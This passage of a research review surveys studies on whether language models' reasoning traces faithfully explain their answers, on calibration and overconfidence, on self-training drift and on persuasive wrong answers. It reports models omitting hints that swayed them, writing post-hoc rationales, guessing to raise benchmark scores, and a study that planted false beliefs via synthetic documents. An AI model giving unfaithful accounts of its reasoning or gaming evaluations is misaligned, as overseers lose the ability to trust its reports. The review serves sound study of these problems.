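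Both studies trained models from scratch on a single kind of problem, which is very different from pretraining on the web. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. Swapped traces are also a much cruder fault than the double-counting solution to the course problem, which at least discusses the right courses.

### How researchers test faithfulness

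A checking program can find invalid steps, but it can't show whether a valid step helped produce the answer. To test that, researchers change something and see whether the trace and the answer change.

One method is to ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue such as "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C". If the model switches to C, the cue probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the professor. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues (2023) created a subtler cue by reordering the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

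The other main method is to edit the trace. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the edits that Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced in an early study: making the model answer without its reasoning, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing the steps, and replacing them with meaningless tokens. If removing the steps or inserting a mistake does not change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on the steps. Lanham and colleagues found that this dependence varied a good deal from task to task.

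### What the hint tests found

The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful reasoning traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures of 2025 do not hold for reasoning models in general. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

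A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a final answer may leave out most of what the trace contains anyway. Three ways of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a trace doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a trace can still be faithful. No explanation lists every influence on an answer, and a trace that omits one may still describe the rest of the computation correctly. An omission is most serious when the trace gives a seemingly complete argument for option C that the model would never have produced without the professor's hint.

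Evidence from internal activations suggests that models do write steps that support their answers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) trained probes on activations recorded before the models had written any of their reasoning trace. The probes were as accurate as another language model that read the whole trace at predicting whether a model would use a hint, so at least part of the decision seems to come before the explanation.

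### What the editing tests found

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in subjects from mathematics to law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a believable but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The team inserted this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only cases in which the argument contradicted the model's usual view.

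An output had to meet two conditions to count as faithful. Its reasoning and answer had to agree, both with and without the inserted argument, unless the model explicitly identified the flaw that made it change course. The argument also had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. By this standard, 49.7 percent of outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful outputs (73 percent) and Magistral-Small the lowest (26 percent). By subject, the share was lowest for programming (24 percent) and mathematics (28 percent) and highest for legal questions (70 percent).

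Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the insertion. Often the model moved from the flawed argument to a different conclusion without saying why, much as models silently bypassed planted errors in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. Users would often want this behavior. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that a model that can already answer correctly must either follow the bad reasoning to a wrong answer or give the right answer unfaithfully. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect resistance to bad arguments, even though the text still does not explain the answer.

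Models can also do useful computation that readers cannot reconstruct from the text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), meaningless filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on another.

All these tests use hints or edits that can make a model's answer differ from what its stated reasons support, so the high rates above should not be read as rates for everyday use. On ordinary questions without hints or edits, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning only rarely, and it describes most traces as faithful and informative.

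### Could mistaken explanations teach unfaithful reasoning?

People often decide on an answer first and explain it afterwards. A forum user might look up an answer in the back of a textbook and then invent a method that seems to give it. A model trained on many such posts might learn to reach an answer in some other way and then write steps that sound like a reason for it.

The closest causal test comes from Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained tiny three-layer models from scratch on 2 million sums with one intermediate step, such as

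$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

where every number is a remainder after division by 97, so −1 becomes 96. They then replaced a number in some of the questions and some of the intermediate steps with a random one. The final answer always remained the correct answer to the original question.

A trained model can finish the calculation from the intermediate step, which is faithful, or it can work out the answer directly from the question and ignore the step. To find out which it does, the team changed the number in the step and checked whether the answer changed.

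The models relied on the steps when the steps contained little noise, but above a certain level of noise they relied on the question instead. Suppose 10 percent of the steps and 1 percent of the questions are corrupted. A model that relies on the step can be right about 90 percent of the time, and one that relies on the question about 99 percent, so next-token training eventually favours relying on the question. In a run with these noise levels, the model first relied on the step, then became very uncertain whenever the step and the question disagreed, and finally ignored the step.

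The models kept relying on the steps even after the question became slightly more reliable than the steps. Finishing the calculation from the step takes one operation, while starting from the question takes two, and training seems to favour the simpler rule. When the team made the questions harder, it took more noise in the steps to make the models switch to the question. If this explanation is right, unfaithful reasoning should appear first on easy problems, which a model can solve without its steps.

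However, the wrong steps in this experiment led to right answers, while most mistaken explanations lead to wrong ones. In the double-counting solution to the course problem, the steps are wrong, but the answer, 12, follows from them. Training on such solutions should therefore teach a model to reason invalidly but faithfully, giving answers that follow from its steps. The lucky solution, which reaches 9 by a faulty count, is closer to what Wang and colleagues tested if a model would not get 9 by following its stated plan. Grading by final answers keeps the lucky solution and discards the double-counting one, so it could make traces less faithful while making answers more accurate. Nobody seems to have tested this.

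### Training on explanations written with the answer in view

Developers sometimes create explanations backwards on purpose. They have a question and a good answer but no reasoning, so they show both to a model and ask it to write the steps in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the visible answer shapes such a trace. For a question *Q*, an answer *A* and a trace of *T* tokens, they computed

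$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(r_t \mid Q, r_{<t}) - H(r_t \mid Q, A, r_{<t})\Big]$$

where *H* is the model's uncertainty about the next token *r*ₜ, given the tokens before it. The score is high if seeing the answer makes the trace much easier to predict. Telling the model not to reveal the answer made the trace share slightly fewer words with it but *raised* this score. The traces looked more independent of the answer while depending on it more.

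Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 100,000 backwards explanations. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 70.0 to 33.3 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 73.3 to 56.7 percent. Scores fell less, to 44.2 and 59.2 percent, when the training traces depended less on the answer. But the training questions came from a general chat site and contained little contest mathematics, which could account for much of the loss.

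A smaller comparison gives a better idea of the effect of working backwards. On a test of open-ended questions, a model trained on explanations written this way scored 44.0, and one trained on a strong model's ordinary reasoning scored 45.2. With a different teacher model, the scores were 35.4 and 37.8. The differences are small, and the experiments measured only the quality of the answers, not whether the trained models' reasoning was faithful.

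*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) shows that the style of such explanations carries over to a model trained on them. The teacher model was given the recorded product of each chemical reaction while it wrote its traces, and it reversed an earlier step in only 10.6 percent of them. The student model did so in every trace before fine-tuning and in 12.6 percent afterwards. The prompt also called for short, structured traces, so access to the answer may not be the reason the teacher rarely reversed a step. Either way, the student learned to write as if the answer were known from the start, which a reader could easily mistake for confidence in a sound method.

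A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on sound explanations, mistaken ones, and ones that people wrote after deciding, and then measure the models' faithfulness with hints and edits. No published study appears to have done this with real explanations, in pretraining or fine-tuning.

There is more evidence for a different cause, which is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same models at different stages of training:

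| Stage | MiMo-7B, faithful outputs | Olmo-3-7B, faithful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Training models to imitate worked examples changed the scores little, but adding reinforcement learning lowered them by 10 to 14 points. The first Olmo figure is hard to compare with the others because far fewer of that model's outputs qualified for the test. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that process both images and text.

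Reinforcement learning can also make traces less valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied it to the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, the model's accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The model trained on loop-free mazes improved without losing validity, so the decline is not inevitable. Still, an unfaithful or invalid trace from a finished reasoning model is poor evidence about the explanations in its pretraining data, because later training may have caused the fault.

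## Does learning from confident errors make a model overconfident?

A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies. Mistaken explanations can cause overconfidence on particular questions when many people make the same mistake and the model learns to expect their answer. There is little evidence that these explanations make a model overconfident in general. Pretrained models tend to be well calibrated on ordinary questions despite the errors in their training text, and the clearest damage to calibration comes from later training.

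No published study seems to have trained otherwise identical models, some on correct explanations and others on mistaken ones, and then compared their confidence. The evidence comes instead from mathematical arguments, measurements of existing models, and fine-tuning experiments that did not test mistaken explanations specifically.

### Two properties of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in an answer by the probability the model assigns to it, by how often the model repeats it over many attempts, or by how certain the model's wording is. *Calibration* is how closely this confidence matches the model's accuracy. A calibrated model is right 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent.

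The usual measure of the mismatch is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. An invented example has 100 answers in three bins:

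| Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 50% | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| 30 | 75% | 60% | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| 50 | 95% | 80% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.13. Because the model is overconfident in every bin, this equals the difference between its average confidence (81 percent) and its accuracy (68 percent).

*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, AUROC is 0.65 if answers in the same bin count as ties.

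A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other. Lowering the confidence in the three bins to 50, 60 and 80 percent would bring the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.65. Giving every answer a confidence of 68 percent would also bring the ECE to zero, but it would lower the AUROC to 0.5. A reader could then no longer use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

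### Calibrated to the corpus

In the earlier example, seven of ten forum threads give 12 as the answer to the course problem, so next-token training pushes the model's probability for 12 towards 0.7. A model that reaches this value is perfectly calibrated to the corpus, even though it assigns 70 percent probability to a wrong answer.

How much this harms calibration to the truth depends on how often the majority is right. Suppose a corpus contains 100 questions whose answers all split 70 to 30, and the model always picks the majority answer with 70 percent confidence. If the majority is right on 70 of the questions, the model is calibrated to the truth. If the majority is right on all 100, the model is underconfident by 30 points. If all 100 questions invite double-counting and the majority is always wrong, the model is overconfident by 70 points. Coherent errors are therefore the main danger,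 since random errors scatter over many answers and mostly lower confidence in the right answer without raising it much for any wrong one.

Some theoretical work excludes this problem by definition. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one widely used framework for studying false statements by models has no notion of truth apart from the documents. It counts a statement as a fact if it could appear in the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on the forum would be stating a fact when it answered 12.

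Real pretrained models' confidence matches their accuracy better than the course example might suggest. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models from four families answer each of a set of trivia and mathematics questions 50 times. They grouped answers with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, and size made little difference.

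Their explanation is that training should correct miscalibration when doing so is an easy way to lower the loss. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on some group of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. It could lower its loss by moving a little probability away from its top answers to those questions. To do this, the model must predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to reach each answer, which it usually can't do when it has to work through a mathematics problem step by step. Pretrained models that reasoned in steps were indeed badly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident. On school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right but came up in a much smaller share of their attempts.

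The argument implies only that a model will be calibrated to text like its training text. The good calibration results against true answers suggest that what people write about trivia and school mathematics is a fair guide to what is true. These results do not rule out overconfidence on questions that most people get wrong, because a few such questions would hardly change a test's average.

### Facts that appear only once

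Models also make confident errors that they did not copy from anyone. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a calibrated pretrained model must invent some facts even if its training text contains no errors.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone had for lunch. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of such facts, and 200 of the facts appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20 percent of new statements from the same source will be facts that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model therefore assigns about 20 percent of its probability to statements that are not in the corpus. Nearly all of that 20 percent goes to false statements, because the model has no way to distinguish them from the true ones and they are far more numerous. For each person's birthday,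 for example, there is one correct date and about 364 wrong ones.

The simplest version of the theorem holds for at least 99 percent of possible training sets, provided that no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the others:

$$\text{invention rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible inventions}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *MF* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents, *n*. The last two terms are usually tiny, so a model can invent much less than the *MF* rate only if it is miscalibrated. (Calibration in this theorem compares the model's probabilities for statements with how often the statements occur in text, not with scores on a test.)

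Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple word-prediction models on facts about films and varying the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the rate of invented facts rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. They then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some of the training examples, in some cases as few as 5 percent. This reduced the rate of invented facts by up to 40 percent without lowering accuracy. Miao and Kearns see this result as a reason to question the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data.

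None of this applies to the course problem. Kalai and Vempala assume that every statement in the corpus is true, and they find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes on systematic facts, which follow from rules. The number of possible programmes is a systematic fact. Repeating the double-counting method also makes a model more confident in 12, whereas repetition of a true but obscure fact helps it avoid inventing a false one.

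A later paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), covers more kinds of error. It shows that any text-generating model can also classify statements as true or false, if we count a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a calibrated model, the rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, so anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart also causes false output. One such cause is that the facts follow no pattern, as with people's birthdays. Another is a model poorly suited to the task, such as one that has to count the letters in a word it receives as a few multi-letter tokens.

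That paper has one short paragraph on mistakes copied from training text, under the phrase "Garbage in, Garbage out". Kalai and colleagues expect such mistakes to push error rates above the lower bounds they prove, but they do not analyse them formally. They also note that later training reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions. Their theorems imply that a model's confident falsehood need not have come from a mistaken page, because pretraining on perfect text would produce some falsehoods too.

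### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to choose the ones that guess.

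Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that answers with confidence *c* can then expect to score

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

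A model that is 70 percent confident in 12 should answer 12 under ordinary grading. It should also answer at a threshold of 0.5, where its confidence implies an expected gain of 0.4 points, but it loses 1 point because 12 is wrong. At 0.75 it should abstain, which avoids the error, but only because three of the ten threads gave a different answer. If 19 of 20 threads had given 12, the model would answer 12 even at a threshold of 0.9.

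Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave such instructions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With deductions of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. These finished models were clearly overconfident, but the test covered obscure facts, not popular mistakes.

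Measurements before and after later training support the same conclusion. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a Mistral model was better calibrated after pretraining, and after fine-tuning on example answers, than after further training on judgements about which of two answers is better. Their theory offers an explanation, since fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research finding that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right.

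Fine-tuning on examples can also make calibration worse. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that it did so in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the fine-tuning data. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), the effect depended on what the model already knew. When Llama3-8B trained mostly on familiar material, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. On unfamiliar material, accuracy and confidence rose together. A model that had picked up a popular mistake in pretraining might grow more confident in it when fine-tuned on explanations that repeat it, but this is a guess, because the experiment did not include mistaken material.

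### Fine-tuning with and without rationales

Fine-tuning on written rationales can also change a model's confidence. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B twice on each of 18 tasks, once with only the answer to each question and once with a rationale by GPT-3.5 before the answer. They measured confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and calculating the share that matched the most common one.

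Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems, but they lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. They improved calibration, compared with training on bare answers, on 12 of the 18. These are the average ECEs on the five tasks where calibration improved most:

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.059 |

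On these tasks, training on bare answers ruined the model's calibration, while training with rationales left it slightly better calibrated than before.

Accuracy and calibration improved or worsened together. Across the tasks, each extra point of accuracy from rationales came with about 0.75 points less calibration error (ECE). Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, since rationales helped most on hard ones. Much of the link may be arithmetic, because the ECE of an overconfident model is roughly its confidence minus its accuracy. If accuracy rises and confidence stays the same, ECE falls. The result is therefore only weak evidence that rationales teach a model to recognise its mistakes.

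Zhu and colleagues kept only rationales that led to the right answer, so they did not test mistaken ones, except any that reached that answer by luck. Under their measure of confidence, the effect of a mistaken rationale would probably depend on the kind of error. If a model has learned to make slips, it will make them in different places on different attempts, so its answers will disagree and its confidence will be low. But if it has learned the double-counting method, it will reach 12 on all ten attempts and appear 100 percent sure.

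### Phrases of certainty

People also express confidence in words, and training data contains many phrases that do so next to both right and wrong answers. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) tested how such phrases affect a model when they appear in its prompt. The study placed 50 phrases, such as "I think it's" and "I'm certain it's", after a trivia question and just before the model's answer.

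GPT-3 was less accurate after phrases of certainty than after phrases of uncertainty, averaging 40 percent compared with 47 percent over four sets of questions. Verbs that take the truth of a claim for granted lowered accuracy the most. After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named only 14 percent of capital cities correctly, while many other phrases led to perfect scores. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on one set of questions but with a smaller gap, scoring 79.3 percent after phrases that stress certainty and 82.2 percent after hedges.

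Zhou and colleagues found a possible reason in the Stack Exchange posts of the Pile, an open training corpus:

| Phrases | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People who ask for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who answer often hedge out of politeness. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" in the Pile, 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete confidence. A model that has learned these patterns would give a good answer a higher probability after a hedge than after an expression of certainty.

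This explanation fits the results, but Zhou and colleagues did not train any models on altered text to test it. Their counts also do not show whether confident forum answers are wrong more often than hesitant ones. Many mistaken explanations contain no such phrase, including the double-counting reply, which simply multiplies 2 by 6.

More recent models also make poor use of explicit statements about reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on four-option questions, with prompts that included an "independent predictor's" choice and how often that predictor was right. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's choice even when its stated accuracy was 25 percent, no better than chance, or 0 percent. On average, they moved more when the stated accuracy was 1 percent than when it was 5 percent.

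Those experiments changed only the prompt. *Believe It or Not* (2025), the closest test of training, trained models on machine-written documents that presented false claims as fact. Before this training, a Llama model rated the documents on many of the subjects as very likely to be synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Afterwards it rated the documents as more realistic, in some cases more realistic than real web text. Either the model did not take the documents' realism into account during training, or doing so had little effect on what it learned. Nobody appears to have tested whether hedges have as little effect as signs of machine authorship. If they do, a mistaken post that begins "I may be wrong, but" would teach the mistake about as well as a confident one.

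A model's wording can also change independently of its underlying confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers to a question, measures how much they agree, adds a hedge that reflects the level of agreement, and fine-tunes the model on the hedged answers. The method is meant to leave the answers unchanged. After this fine-tuning, the model trained on the ten threads would say something like "It's probably 12", which expresses its confidence accurately but is still wrong.

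The confident tone of chat assistants probably comes more from later training than from forums. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies how models change the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. It considers whether models learned to overstate certainty from genres such as science journalism, which often drops the hedges in the original research. But it also cites a study by Zhou and colleagues (2024), in which models came to prefer phrases of certainty only after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The human preference data used in that training penalised expressions of uncertainty. This evidence comes from question answering, so it may not apply to rewriting.

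### Five rounds of training on a model's own answers

A model's own errors are another source of confident mistakes. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured how a model's confidence changes when it repeatedly trains on its own answers, which can eventually lead to model collapse. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia and search-engine questions, fine-tuned it on those answers without checking them, and repeated the process for five rounds. After each round they tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions on other material.

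They separated two kinds of change. One was in discrimination. The other was in how confident the model is overall, which they call its *temperature*, after a setting that rescales a model's probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *zᵢ* is the model's raw score for option *i*. Raising *T* spreads the probability more evenly, and lowering it concentrates the probability on the top option.

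The original model had an average confidence of 96.3 percent but an accuracy of only 57.3 percent. It had little room to become more confident, and almost any change that lowered its confidence would have looked like an improvement. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated it first, using a temperature of about 10.5, and kept that temperature fixed for the later rounds. They report *drift*, the model's average confidence minus its accuracy at the fixed temperature.

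After five rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly, from 0.573 to 0.567, and so had AUROC, from 0.711 to 0.704. Drift had reached +0.049, so the model was about five percentage points too confident. Accuracy also fell on the fifth of the questions where it was most confident, from 0.867 to 0.800, or from about 104 right answers in 120 to 96.

### Why the model became more confident

It may seem obvious that a model which trains on its own answers will become surer of them. On average it should not, if the answers are exact samples from its own probabilities. The average push that training gives to the parameters θ is then zero:

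$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) \;=\; \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, 1 \;=\; 0$$

The first step holds because the gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p*, divided by *p*. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

For example, suppose a model gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.96 and the answer 9 a probability of 0.04. Training on 12 raises its score relative to 9 by an amount proportional to only 0.04, because the model already gave 12 a high probability. Training on 9 lowers that relative score by an amount proportional to 0.96. The model samples 12 far more often than 9, so the frequent small increases and rare large decreases cancel on average (0.96 × 0.04 − 0.04 × 0.96 = 0).

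Sumit and colleagues' standard procedure broke this balance in two ways. First, it used a common sampling rule that keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as are needed to cover 95 percent of the probability. In the example, 12 covers 96 percent alone, so the model would never sample 9, and nothing would cancel the pushes towards 12. A single token was enough to cover 95 percent at 73 percent of the steps in the first round, and at 90 percent by the end. The procedure also trained on each answer twice. The second pass reused the old answer instead of drawing a new one from the updated model, which pulled the model towards that answer.

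To find out how much each cause mattered, the team tracked entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is while it writes its answers. The model kept 79.5 percent of its entropy per round under the standard procedure, 85.6 percent with exact sampling, and 94.4 percent with a single pass over each answer. A control that trained twice on half of the answers, which took the same number of training steps as the single pass, kept 88.1 percent. Repetition therefore explains most of the entropy loss, and training less explains only part of the benefit of a single pass.

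When the team combined exact sampling with a single pass, entropy stayed flat, as the derivation predicts, though they ran this version only once. The model still ended up underconfident by 7.3 points on the multiple-choice test, so stable entropy in one kind of answer evidently does not guarantee stable calibration in another.

### What the remedies repaired

Sumit and colleagues also tested several ways to keep self-training from going wrong. The table gives averages over three runs of each:

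| Training procedure | Drift | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | about 0 | 0.711 | 0.867 |
| Standard | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| Single pass over each answer | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Ignoring tokens the model already predicts with over 90% confidence | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| Reward for higher entropy | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Less weight on tokens the model already predicts well (focal loss) | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
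| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
| Half the answers replaced with reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 |

A single pass, ignoring confident tokens, and rewarding entropy all kept overall confidence close to where it started, but none clearly improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. The focal loss and the two samples improved the ranking but made the model underconfident. Mixing in reference answers made it the most underconfident and left its accuracy about the same.

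Changing the temperature removed most of this underconfidence. After each round, the team chose a new temperature so that the model's average uncertainty on the test questions matched that of the calibrated original, a method that requires no answer key. With this correction, the focal-loss model's ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.090 of standard training, and its AUROC was 0.750, versus 0.699 for standard training.

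Training a model only on its most confident answers is a popular safeguard, but it seemed to backfire. The model became overconfident by 4.6 points when it trained on the most confident half of its answers, while training on a random half caused almost no drift. This result comes from a single run, but the analysis of sampling predicts it, because the selection removes the less expected answers that hold confidence down.

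The differences in the table are small, and they come from one small model and one multiple-choice test. The experiment also did not separate the effects of training on wrong answers and right ones. The zero-gradient argument applies to both, so exact self-training should neither strengthen nor correct a mistake on average. Training on answers drawn with truncated sampling, however, should strengthen any answer the model already strongly favours.

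Changing the temperature cannot correct such a mistake either, because it never changes the order of the options. If a model gives 12 a probability of 0.7 and 9 a probability of 0.3, doubling the temperature moves them to about 0.6 and 0.4, but no temperature makes 9 more likely than 12.

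## Do models become convincing when they are wrong?

A model's confidence in a wrong answer does little harm if the person who asked can see that the answer is wrong. A *persuasive error* is a wrong answer that readers accept because of how the model argues for it. One good experiment shows that training on human approval can make a model's errors more persuasive. There is no comparable evidence that mistaken explanations in web text have the same effect.

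Researchers measure persuasion by showing some readers a wrong answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation, then counting how many in each group accept it. Suppose 50 of 100 readers accept 12 as the answer to the course problem when they see no explanation, and 65 of another 100 accept it when they also see the double-counting method. The explanation then raises acceptance by 15 percentage points. Repeating the comparison with right answers shows whether explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones or just make them more likely to accept both.

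Even a faithful explanation can make a wrong answer look right. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that Ajwani and colleagues (2025) call this effect "adversarial helpfulness", though it requires no intent to mislead.

### Programmers who preferred wrong answers

In the best-known early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow to the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They checked each answer by hand against the accepted human answer, official documentation and other sources, and found errors in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers.

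They then asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones, without telling them which was which. The programmers could run code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82 percent of the time, and 77.27 percent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. When an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39.34 percent of the time.

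The 77 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds because ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions wrongly. Programmers who ignored correctness would have picked wrong answers about 62 percent of the time. The figure is also based on only about 20 preferences from 56 comparisons. Overall, the programmers rated the human answers as more correct.

Seven of the 12 said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations seemed logical and its solutions were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. In a separate sample of 2,000 questions, a word-counting program rated ChatGPT's answers as more formal, analytical and confident than human ones, with fewer words for negative emotions and less sense of risk. Some of ChatGPT's answers included phrases such as "this will certainly fix it".

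Models have become far better at programming since then, so the 52 percent figure doesn't reflect current error rates. Fewer errors also mean fewer believed errors, even if each one is more convincing. If a model is wrong 52 percent of the time and readers miss 39 percent of its errors, about 20 percent of its answers are errors that readers believe. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time and readers miss 80 percent of its errors, that share falls to 4 percent. But people have less reason to check a model that is usually right.

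Kabir and colleagues could not determine why the wrong answers were convincing. ChatGPT may have imitated fluent but mistaken text from the web. Its developers also trained it on human approval, which may have rewarded whatever convinces people. Or the readers may have taken fluent writing as a sign of competence, as they might with any author. These causes can work together, since approval training can reward a fluent error only if people believe it. Separating them requires experiments that change one and hold the others fixed.

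### The same answer with and without an argument

The effect on readers is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can keep the model the same and randomly choose who sees an explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI system. Some saw only a verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

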